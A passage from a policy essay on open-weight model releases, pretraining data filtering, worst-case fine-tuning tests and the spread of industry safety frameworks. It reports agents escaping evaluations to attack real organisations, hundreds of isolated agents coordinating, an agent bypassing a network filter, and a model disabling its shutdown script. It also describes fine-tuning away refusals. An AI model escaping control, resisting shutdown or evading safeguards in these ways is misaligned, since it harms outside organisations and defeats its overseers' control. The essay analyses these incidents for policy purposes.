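The filter used a list of technical terms drawn from 24,453 documents on biology that could be misused. A simple search flagged every document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the pretraining text. The strict version discarded everything flagged. A milder version sent the flagged documents from the last phase of training to a classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

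O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with a published set of harmless questions on related biology, to avoid handling real instructions for weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time, so the questions needed some repair. In a version where the models judged each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss of general knowledge.

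The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text to teach them what they had missed. The models remained substantially resistant after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which many businesses do with no harmful purpose, did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking.

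How much protection this gives depends on how hard the missing material is to find. Computing time is a minor obstacle, since Casper and colleagues suggest thousands of training steps may cost only tens of dollars. Good data is harder to get. The harmless research dataset that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions, and they expect dangerous material to require rarer expertise. They did not measure how much effort an attacker would need.

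Filtered models can also use knowledge supplied to them, and they answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this in unmodified models, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. The model may add little, since people who can find the right passage could read it themselves. But experts search better than novices, and Casper and colleagues point out that nobody had tested whether large models with expert knowledge also search better than those without it.

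OpenAI got a more discouraging result with gpt-oss. It filtered the pretraining data for dangerous content and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without the reduction. Halving a dataset is much weaker than removing it, since a model can learn a fact from the copies that remain. The comparison was also less controlled than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, because OpenAI did not train two models that differed only in this reduction.

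Results from 2026 mostly support filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, though the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. The same paper describes an experiment on Evo 2, a biological model whose developers had left certain viral genomes out of its training data. Fine-tuning on those genomes improved some of the abilities the developers had wanted to limit. The experiment can't show how much protection the filter gave, because nobody knows how capable the model would have been without it.

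Another method gathers the risky knowledge in a small set of parameters during training, so the developer can delete those parameters before release. One training run then produces both a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everybody else. This would suit a developer that sells access to its best model and publishes a safer copy.

Filtering suits biology better than hacking. Offensive and defensive computer skills overlap so much that Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate them. A developer can also teach these skills through practice after pretraining, as Z.ai did. Filtering is most promising in biology, where lead time helps least and the other defences are weakest.

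### Testing what others could make of a model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous somebody else could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company took the attacker's role, using its own best training methods. The team assumed a technically skilled attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. They reduced refusals almost to zero without harming the model's general ability, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

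According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), one of the two questions behind the decision to release was whether an attacker could raise the model to the company's High level of danger, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help with a known threat. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the modified model did not reach that level. It generally did worse than o3, an OpenAI model already judged below High, and it failed every simulated network attack unless it received hints.

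OpenAI also examined whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most of the tests, some existing open-weight model already scored about as well as the modified gpt-oss. In outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the modified gpt-oss averaged about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web access. OpenAI did not give rival models the same training, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added.

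Özcan and colleagues object that the company relied on its own framework, without external oversight, and compared its model with a baseline that rises as new models are released. Wallace and colleagues raise much the same concern about the baseline. If each new release may exceed the last by three points, ten releases can add 30 points without any of them looking like a significant advance. Because GLM-5.3 is now available to everyone, a developer could publish another model that builds browser exploits equally well and truthfully report that it added little. A fixed limit such as OpenAI's High level prevents this if the developer keeps to it.

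Even a careful test gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could do, because the attacker may know a better method or devise one later. A closed developer can repeat the test as methods improve and tighten its safeguards if necessary, but a developer that has published the weights can't change the copies people have already downloaded. The test is still much better than counting refusals in the unmodified model, which was the usual practice. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release.

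### Releasing in stages

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so a developer can first offer the model as a service, watching for unexpected uses and correcting faults while it still controls every copy. It can also let customers fine-tune the model on its own servers. Casper and colleagues note that a developer doing this to prepare for release would not want to block harmful fine-tuning, because the aim is to see how people might misuse the model once the weights are public.

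The waiting period has to be long enough for faults to show up. The flaw in the invented example took two months to surface, so neither the 11 days Moonshot planned for Kimi K3 nor Z.ai's two weeks with GLM-5.3 would have been long enough to catch it. If Z.ai had waited 90 days, the defenders using Claude Mythos Preview would have had a head start of about 219 days instead of 143. But every week of delay gives customers time to choose a rival's model.

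Some technical methods let developers keep access partial for longer. A developer can publish most of a model and keep the remaining layers on its own servers. But attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part if it is small, and the constant exchange of data slows the model down. Encryption could let people run a model without being able to read its weights, but current methods handle only tens of millions of parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has well over 100 billion.

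Researchers can still trace where a model's weights go after they are published. Some techniques hide an identifying mark in the weights, and others let researchers identify which model a copy descends from using only its weights. A developer can use these techniques to find out how widely a faulty model has spread, but not to repair the copies.

### What happens to lessons about misalignment

Fixes for misalignment survive better than fixes for misuse when weights are published, because most people who run a model want it to be honest and to follow instructions. If a developer trains a model well to do both, the published weights retain that training and few users have reason to remove it. Someone who finds that an old version deletes files or hides its failures will probably be glad to replace it.

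If OpenAI had published the weights of its long-running model, only some of the fixes it made in the summer of 2026 would have survived. The weights would have carried the training that helped the model keep track of its instructions, but every operator would have had to run its own monitor to pause suspicious sessions. OpenAI also could not have suspended everyone's access while it worked on the fix.

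Users may also weaken trained dispositions by accident. The Centre for Future Generations cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training through harmless-looking changes, which standard tests often failed to flag. Those results mainly concern safeguards against harmful answers, so they don't show whether honesty or willingness to be shut down weakens as easily.

People often modify open-weight models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) counts 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. When the original developer publishes a corrected version, the owners of modified versions have to redo their changes on it to get the fix. Some will, but others may not know the original had a fault.

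Researchers disagree about whether filtering can give a model better dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. In earlier experiments, models that had toxic text filtered out of their training data and then received safety training were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. One explanation is that a model needs to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it. By contrast, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports emerging evidence that choices about pretraining data can build strong safeguards against harmful tendencies as well as harmful abilities.

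*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests including fewer stories in training data about AIs that turn on people, in case models learn the role from them. It also suggests leaving out descriptions of how researchers test and monitor AI systems, so that a model is less able to see through the tests. These are still proposals, and a model that searches the web could look the information up.

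Even if a model's good disposition lasts, it protects people only from accidents. Anyone who wanted a deceptive or power-seeking model could train one from published weights, which would be a weakest-link risk if the model were capable enough.

### The case for openness

The strongest collective defence of open weights was Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July that urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the debut of Kimi K3 prompted the letter by showing how close a Chinese open-weight model had come to the leading American models. The letter had 235 signatories by early August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026), and Microsoft later counted more than 270. They included Nvidia, Amazon, Google and Meta, as well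 as OpenAI, which signed after the letter was first published.

The signatories concede that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that closed models are not safe by default either, because intruders can breach the developer and the models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If a few such companies supply everyone, each is a single point of failure. The signatories also argue that open weights let many independent teams look for faults and develop safeguards, and give defenders tools comparable to those of attackers.

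Several episodes from the past two years support this. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model during an emergency because American services refused part of the work. Irregular and CAISI could run Chinese models on their own machines and publish what they found. Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Research on lasting safeguards also needs models that outsiders can modify, and O'Brien and colleagues published their models for that purpose.

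Private hosting is another benefit. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers and keep patients' records there, while a customer of a closed service has to trust the provider's promises. AI Frontiers adds that an organisation can inspect an open-weight model for hidden faults before relying on it and adapt it to local needs. The organisation also doesn't have to worry that the provider will change or withdraw the model.

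The larger danger the article describes is "digital feudalism", in which everyone rents an essential technology from a handful of companies. If AI becomes as important as its developers expect, those companies could decide what other people may do with it. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay that is neutral on a ban, takes this concern seriously and compares owning a model to being a free farmer rather than a serf.

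When weights are published, outsiders can discover a fault without waiting for the company to admit it, and anyone can study a fix that comes with the weights. But nobody can apply that fix to every copy. The benefit is also smaller when a developer publishes little besides the weights, because a follower that wants to copy a data filter needs to know what the filter removed. Casper and colleagues argue that developers should also be open about their methods and tests.

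### Behind the frontier, or in tiers

One compromise is to make publication the last step of iterative deployment, by publishing only models weaker than the best closed ones. OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before the more capable GPT-5, and Meta has suggested that it may keep its most powerful future models closed. This approach lets developers find and fix new dangers in leading closed models before the weights of comparable models come out.

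AI Frontiers replies that this would leave everyone dependent on a few companies for the best AI, on the basis of speculative risks. It argues that restrictions should require confident evidence of harm, and that defences outside the models, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour, remain in place. That argument is less persuasive now than when it appeared in August 2025, at least for hacking, because GLM-5.3 has since shown what a freely available model can do.

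GLM-5.3 also shows a weakness in the compromise, since it trailed the frontier but still built browser exploits about as often as Claude Mythos Preview. As the frontier advances, models a fixed distance behind it will keep getting more dangerous.

The Centre for Future Generations proposes instead that release depend on demonstrated safety. Under its tiered approach, models with few dangerous abilities could be open to all, while more capable ones would have to meet stricter conditions. Özcan and colleagues, who wrote the proposal, suggest that some weights might eventually go only to verified users for approved purposes. It is hard to decide what would demonstrate safety, since safeguards have failed under independent attack and worst-case tests can miss better methods. Requiring proof could effectively ban capable open models, but the rule would change very little if a developer's own assurance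 were enough.

Anthropic, the best-known non-signatory of the July letter, also favours basing the decision on tests. In a reply published three days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He agrees with the letter about competition and customers' control, but doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that in biology an attacker with a capable model might need only widely available materials, while a defence could take years to put in place.

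The two sides agree more on testing than on what should follow from it. AI Frontiers would accept independent evaluation before release if necessary, with developers documenting their decision. Amodei calls harmless open-weight models a public good, but his reply leaves open what should happen to a model that fails the tests. Both sides also have commercial interests. Anthropic sells closed models, and many of the signatories sell chips or cloud services that people use to run open ones.

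Astral Codex Ten would wait to ban open-weight models. It expects that criminals will do visible but limited damage with them before anyone does something catastrophic, and that governments will then act quickly. A ban at that point would stop new releases but would not remove the copies already in circulation, so the plan depends on the early harms coming from models too weak to cause the worst ones. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that AI could improve so fast that no small bioterrorist attack gives warning before a large one.

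Restrictions in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to publish. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that an American ban would cede the market to Chinese models, some of which are more dangerous. He proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety. The United States could then share its safety methods with China, much as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. No known method makes a capable model's safeguards permanent, so the money would have to fund inventing one as well as using it.

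Amodei accepts that tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because biological weapons threaten China too. Hedlin thinks an agreement would be easier if the United States and China both published leading models, since each would then be giving up something similar. He warns that if the United States had published none, China might see an American proposal for safety rules as a pretext for holding back Chinese industry.

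## How safety practices spread without law, and how they unravel

The worldwide safety tests that Amodei wants do not exist yet, so followers have mostly adopted the leaders' practices voluntarily. These practices spread through several channels, and a channel that conveys knowledge well may do little to motivate followers to apply that knowledge.

### How a practice travels

Publishing a method is the easiest way to spread it. After Anthropic released its Petri tool and O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models, any developer could copy the techniques without asking permission. But publishing a method doesn't oblige other developers to spend money on using it.

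Staff who change jobs bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which tests proved useless. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, used to work for OpenAI. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in late 2026 that he told an event in Hong Kong that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a threshold where they could do harm. Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model in the same month. This one case doesn't show that hiring Yao led to the reduction, but a senior hire can bring the will to act as well as the know-how.

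Shared tests let outsiders find a follower's faults and publish them. Fangcun, the Beijing group that found DeepSeek V4.1 Flash disabling its own shutdown script, ran its tests through a service open to any customer. Its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, says in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that the aim was to highlight problems common to all large models. He adds that outsiders can examine open-weight models more closely than closed ones, so careless developers of closed models escape some of this scrutiny.

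Customers mostly demand protection for themselves. A bank that buys an AI agent will ask whether strangers can hijack it, but has little reason to ask whether the same model would help somebody attack a different bank.

Public rankings work through reputation, with mixed success. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting discussions inside companies (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*), though he is not a neutral judge of his own survey. Companies showed little interest at first, but five of the nine answered the latest one. The four that didn't were Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which include all three that failed. A low grade puts little pressure on a company that rejects the standard behind it. Mistral, for example, replied that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose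 customers can add their own controls.

Industry bodies can turn one company's safety practice into a common method. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* links to the forum's technical reports. All four founders are American, so Chinese followers have to learn from the forum's publications rather than its meetings.

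### The Seoul and Chinese commitments

Joint pledges are meant to make developers willing to adopt safety practices. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The American signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Mistral and Zhipu AI, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, also signed. Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined later.

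Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to state what level of severe risk the company would consider intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

The deadline seems to have led many of them to publish safety policies. In August 2024, METR compared the policies of three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, it had nine more to compare (METR, 2025). Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) explicitly presents the company's new framework as following from its promise in Seoul.

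The Seoul commitments worked best on companies that already had a safety policy or were close to writing one. All 12 companies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had signed the commitments, ten at the summit and Nvidia and Magic afterwards. Eight other signatories are not on METR's list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and all three Chinese companies. Some may have published documents that METR did not count. But in November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* listed frameworks for five American developers and none for Z.ai, which had signed 18 months earlier.

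In December 2024, seventeen Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu AI, signed a separate pledge through a national industry alliance. They promised to test their models for serious dangers, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to make internal teams responsible for safety. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) published the following month discussed these promises alongside the rapid progress of Chinese models.

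DeepSeek's conduct over the next year was hard to reconcile with the promise of openness. It published the weights of V3.2 in December 2025, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found that the model's documentation did not mention safety testing before release. The company may have tested in private. Three months earlier, South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (2025) had cited one unnamed source who said DeepSeek was running such evaluations internally.

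### What other developers did after the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how one lesson spread through the industry. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out during a cyber evaluation. The lesson was that agents under test could escape and attack real organisations, so anyone running similar tests needed to check their barriers and records.

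Anthropic was the quickest to disclose incidents of its own. On 30 July, ten days after OpenAI's finding, it revealed that several Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone undisclosed for about three months. The timing suggests that OpenAI's finding prompted Anthropic to check its records or to disclose the incidents, though it might have disclosed them anyway.

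Changes in practice took longer. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. On 26 August, OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood published reports on the attack. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. With these reports, other developers could check whether their own agents had a similar way to communicate. On 31 August, six weeks after OpenAI's finding, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

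Ding and Anderson name only OpenAI and Anthropic as having reported such attacks that summer. Silence from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI could mean that they looked and found nothing, did not look, or kept the results to themselves. Colville found some lesser incidents described in Chinese developers' papers, but an American testing company disclosed Kimi K3's escape from a test environment.

Even at OpenAI, the August repairs did not fully solve the problem. On 20 September, an agent in one of its training runs got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and later that month paused work on its most capable models. A follower that had copied the August repairs exactly might therefore have had the same failure.

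### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

The best evidence that a safety practice can spread to a reluctant follower is DeepSeek's summary of its policy on systemic risks (dangers to society at large), published on 3 December 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek assigns each new model one of three levels by comparing it with existing models.

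| Level | The model's ability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Further analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, added protections, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | The committee's approval, and a written internal record that the remaining risk is safely below the red lines |

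A model can reach L3 in hacking even if its overall scores are mediocre, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model as a service and whether to publish its weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that approval for the service does not carry over to the weights, and that DeepSeek has not yet withheld any model under the policy.

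When DeepSeek tests models intended for download, it will leave out the filters that protect its own service. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), the evaluations cover what a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether the protections work. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

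Testing a model without filters applies one of the main lessons about open weights. But such a test leaves the model's trained refusals in place, whereas OpenAI removed them before testing gpt-oss. Unless DeepSeek does something similar, it will underestimate what other people can modify its models to do.

Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's ethics committee will have at least seven members, from departments including management, security, law, policy, and the model and product teams. The committee may invite outside experts when it thinks they are necessary. Product staff will therefore help decide whether their own work is safe enough to publish, and the written justification for an L3 release stays inside the company.

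Like the baseline that OpenAI used for gpt-oss, these levels move when other developers release stronger models. Suppose DeepSeek had finished a model slightly worse at building browser exploits than GLM-5.3. Before August 2026, the model would have been at L2 or higher for cyberattacks, because no open-weight model could match it. Once Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights, the same model would be at L1 and would not need the committee's approval. The threshold for L3 moves too, so a developer that stays several months behind the closed frontier in every area never reaches it, however dangerous its models become.

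The red lines are meant to stop that slide by marking a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept, whatever others have released. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report, quotes DeepSeek as saying that they rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. That fairly describes the state of the field, and relying on judgement and discussion leaves the committee a great deal of discretion.

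### What Tencent, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai changed

Other Chinese developers had already begun to hold back capabilities. Tencent reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Hy4 before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Ding and Anderson. Alibaba launched a new flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights in August.

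Some of these changes protect more than others. If Moonshot really kept hacking skills out of K3.1 Pro, everyone who downloads the model gets the weaker version, and an attacker would have to train the missing skills back in. Li of Fangcun says removing such material from training data strikes a good but imperfect balance between cost and effectiveness. Z.ai's reviews gave defenders warning but left GLM-5.3 able to build complete browser exploits.

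Alibaba's decision is the hardest to attribute to safety. Withholding the weights restores its ability to monitor users and fix faults, but a company that sells access to its best model also has an obvious commercial reason to keep them. Alibaba had offered Qwen2.5-Max only as a service as early as January 2025, and it still publishes smaller models, including one from its Qwen4 series on 4 December.

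Outsiders have barely checked any of this, and Ding and Anderson report no independent measurement of how far Hy4's or K3.1 Pro's offensive abilities fell. K3.1 Pro would be fairly simple to check because anyone can download it. AISI and CAISI could test it on the same 41 browser flaws and simulated network they used for Kimi K3. Moonshot's claim would gain support if K3.1 Pro did clearly worse than Kimi K3 despite its higher general scores. Repeating the tests after fine-tuning K3.1 Pro would show how easily an attacker could undo the change.

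Fangcun finished its tests of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 25 October, according to Geo.tv's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). DeepSeek published its policy more than five weeks later, so the tests can't show whether the company follows it, but they give outsiders a baseline for judging its next model. A decision to withhold a model would be harder to check, because nobody outside the company could examine the model or tell whether the real reason was commercial.

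### Norm, or anticipation of the state

Ding and Anderson link the reduced cyber abilities to signals from the Chinese government, especially a draft ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. If that is the explanation, these developers are preparing for legal limits, and their restraint is weak evidence of the power of norms.

The timing is inconclusive. The commerce ministry announced its plan no more than about five weeks before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. That is too late to change what a model learns in pretraining, which takes months, but still leaves time to suppress some skills in the final stages. Moonshot may also have heard informally what was coming. Z.ai held its reviews in August, before the draft appeared.

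The government had been giving broader signals for longer. In September 2025, a Chinese standards body published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. In an October commentary, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) stressed that the framework was not binding but noted that it gave regulators a scheme for grading risks and covered open-source models and the misuse of AI for weapons. Version 3.0 followed in September 2026 and, according to the Bulgarian report, contained the first official warning that the most powerful models might get around their safeguards and resist being switched off.

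Foreign rules may also have influenced DeepSeek. Its four risk areas closely match those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which also uses the term "systemic risk" and the idea of a safety margin. DeepSeek may have matched the code because it wants to sell in Europe, or its staff may have borrowed the most detailed template they could find.

DeepSeek had another reason to act. In the autumn of 2026, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. A developer that wants foreign businesses to trust its models has to respond to reports like that, even if no law requires it.

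A norm and an expected law often push in the same direction, and a company doesn't need to decide which it is obeying. But if Beijing drops its draft law, developers that acted only in anticipation of it could put the hacking skills back in their next models. Developers that held back because they had come to see the danger, or because customers expected them to, would have less reason to change.

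### Thirty-nine months against four to eight

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and DeepSeek published its policy in December 2026, about 39 months later. Most estimates of the capability lag fall between four and eight months. A follower six months behind could have matched the leaders' latest models six times before publishing a safety policy.

The contrast is striking, but one pair of dates is not a rate. The interval depends heavily on which follower supplies the second date.

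| Developer | First published framework | Months after Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 |
| xAI | August 2025, after a draft in February | 23 |
| DeepSeek | December 2026 | 39 |
| Mistral | None by June 2026 | More than 32 |

The five companies that published a framework took 18 months on average. This average understates how long frameworks take to spread, because it leaves out Mistral and any other developer that has yet to publish one.

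Counting the delay from September 2023 is also unfair to DeepSeek, which was only a few months old then and had no model that anyone considered dangerous. DeepSeek first came close to the leaders in January 2025, with its R1 model. Counting from then, the delay is 23 months, still about three times the longest of the usual lag estimates.

A published framework is also an unreliable sign of practice. If the South China Morning Post's source was right, DeepSeek was testing for severe risks at least 15 months before it published a policy. xAI had published a framework, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure connecting it to release decisions. Other lessons spread at different speeds. Anthropic took ten days to follow OpenAI in disclosing attacks by its agents, while DeepSeek released its next model without blocking a publicly known bypass.

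The dates therefore don't show how many months the average lesson takes to spread. But among the companies in the table, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind published within eight months, and both were leaders themselves. Norms alone are therefore unlikely to bring a follower's safeguards up to date before its capabilities catch up.

### Promises with an exit

Leading developers were loosening their safety frameworks while followers were still adopting them. Anthropic's October 2024 policy already allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

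OpenAI adopted a similar competitor clause in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The clause lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

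In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommends some protections to the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt them too. Guarding a model's weights against theft, for example, achieves less if a rival leaves the weights of an equally dangerous model unguarded.

Meta's 2025 framework has no separate clause about competitors, but its definition of danger can have the same effect, because it depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival has already released a model that gives the same help, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables that catastrophe.

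In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also commits Anthropic to publishing regular risk reports and trying to match or surpass competitors' safety work.

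This is Karnofsky's minefield argument, adopted as company policy. It has some force, because one developer's pause does not reduce a weakest-link risk that comes from another. It is weaker for misalignment in the leaders' own most capable models, which no follower can yet build. If Anthropic's newest system is the first that could escape control, a rival's carelessness with an older system is a poor reason for Anthropic to go ahead.

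Critics reply that such promises matter most when competition makes them hard to keep. Axios reported in July 2026 that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Their judgement is therefore partisan, but it agrees with OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents.

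Another objection is that small increases in risk can add up. If one of the nine careful developers in the earlier example relaxes its safeguards until its yearly risk rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, the total rises only from 5.9% to 6.2%, and that developer can fairly say it has made little difference. If all nine do so for the same reason, the total rises to 9.2%. OpenAI's condition about overall risk guards against this only if the company counts the risk added by other developers likely to follow its example.

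One developer's silence can be enough to start safety practices unraveling. When DeepSeek published nothing about safety tests for V3.2, Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, called the apparent omission extremely irresponsible. He also said American companies might use it to justify releasing dangerous models of their own, on the grounds that such models will exist anyway. DeepSeek may have run the tests, but its rivals had no way to know, and a competitor clause encourages a company to assume that a rival has not.

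Better information about followers could therefore help hold the leaders to their promises. If outside testers confirm that K3.1 Pro has lost much of its ability to attack, OpenAI will find it harder to cite Moonshot as a reason to relax. DeepSeek's policy could have the same effect if DeepSeek publishes enough for others to check whether it follows the policy.

A developer can weaken its safety promises and still slow down for safety. In November 2026, OpenAI said that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January to gain time for better safeguards, according to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. Nine months before this delay, Anthropic had given up its general promise to pause.

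The delay is good evidence that Anthropic still takes the danger seriously, but it does less for the rest of the industry than a binding promise would. A competitor that wanted to slow down could plan around a firm commitment more safely than around a decision that Anthropic may reverse as soon as somebody else pulls ahead. 刘 has the same doubt about DeepSeek and is unsure whether companies will keep rules they wrote for themselves once safety conflicts with profit.

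## Which developers the law reaches

A law can make a company keep a safeguard that costs it money, even if the company would have dropped the safeguard had it been only company policy. But a law binds only the developers that fit its definitions. Legislators have mostly based these definitions on how much computing power a developer uses, how much it earns, or whether it runs its model as a service, and many followers fall outside at least one of the three.

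### The European Union

The EU's AI Act reaches furthest. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, even as a free download, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025, the makers of new models have had to document them for regulators and for businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers that release their weights under a free and open licence can skip the documentation.

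They lose that exemption if the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), and the European Commission can designate smaller models because of their capabilities. The developer must then test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks found, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

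This threshold catches at least some Chinese models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. But a strong follower can stay below the threshold. A common approximation counts six operations per training token for each parameter the model uses to process that token. DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The Commission would have to designate a model like that individually.

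Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, examine their models, order them to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market, and fine them. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company the size of Z.ai, the maximum would be €15 million, around a sixth of its 2025 revenue. The powers are four months old, so little is known about how they work against a company with no office in Europe.

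A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance another way. Signing doesn't guarantee good practice, since Mistral failed the AI Safety Index. However, the index's reviewers stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission could impose fines.

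### California, New York and Illinois

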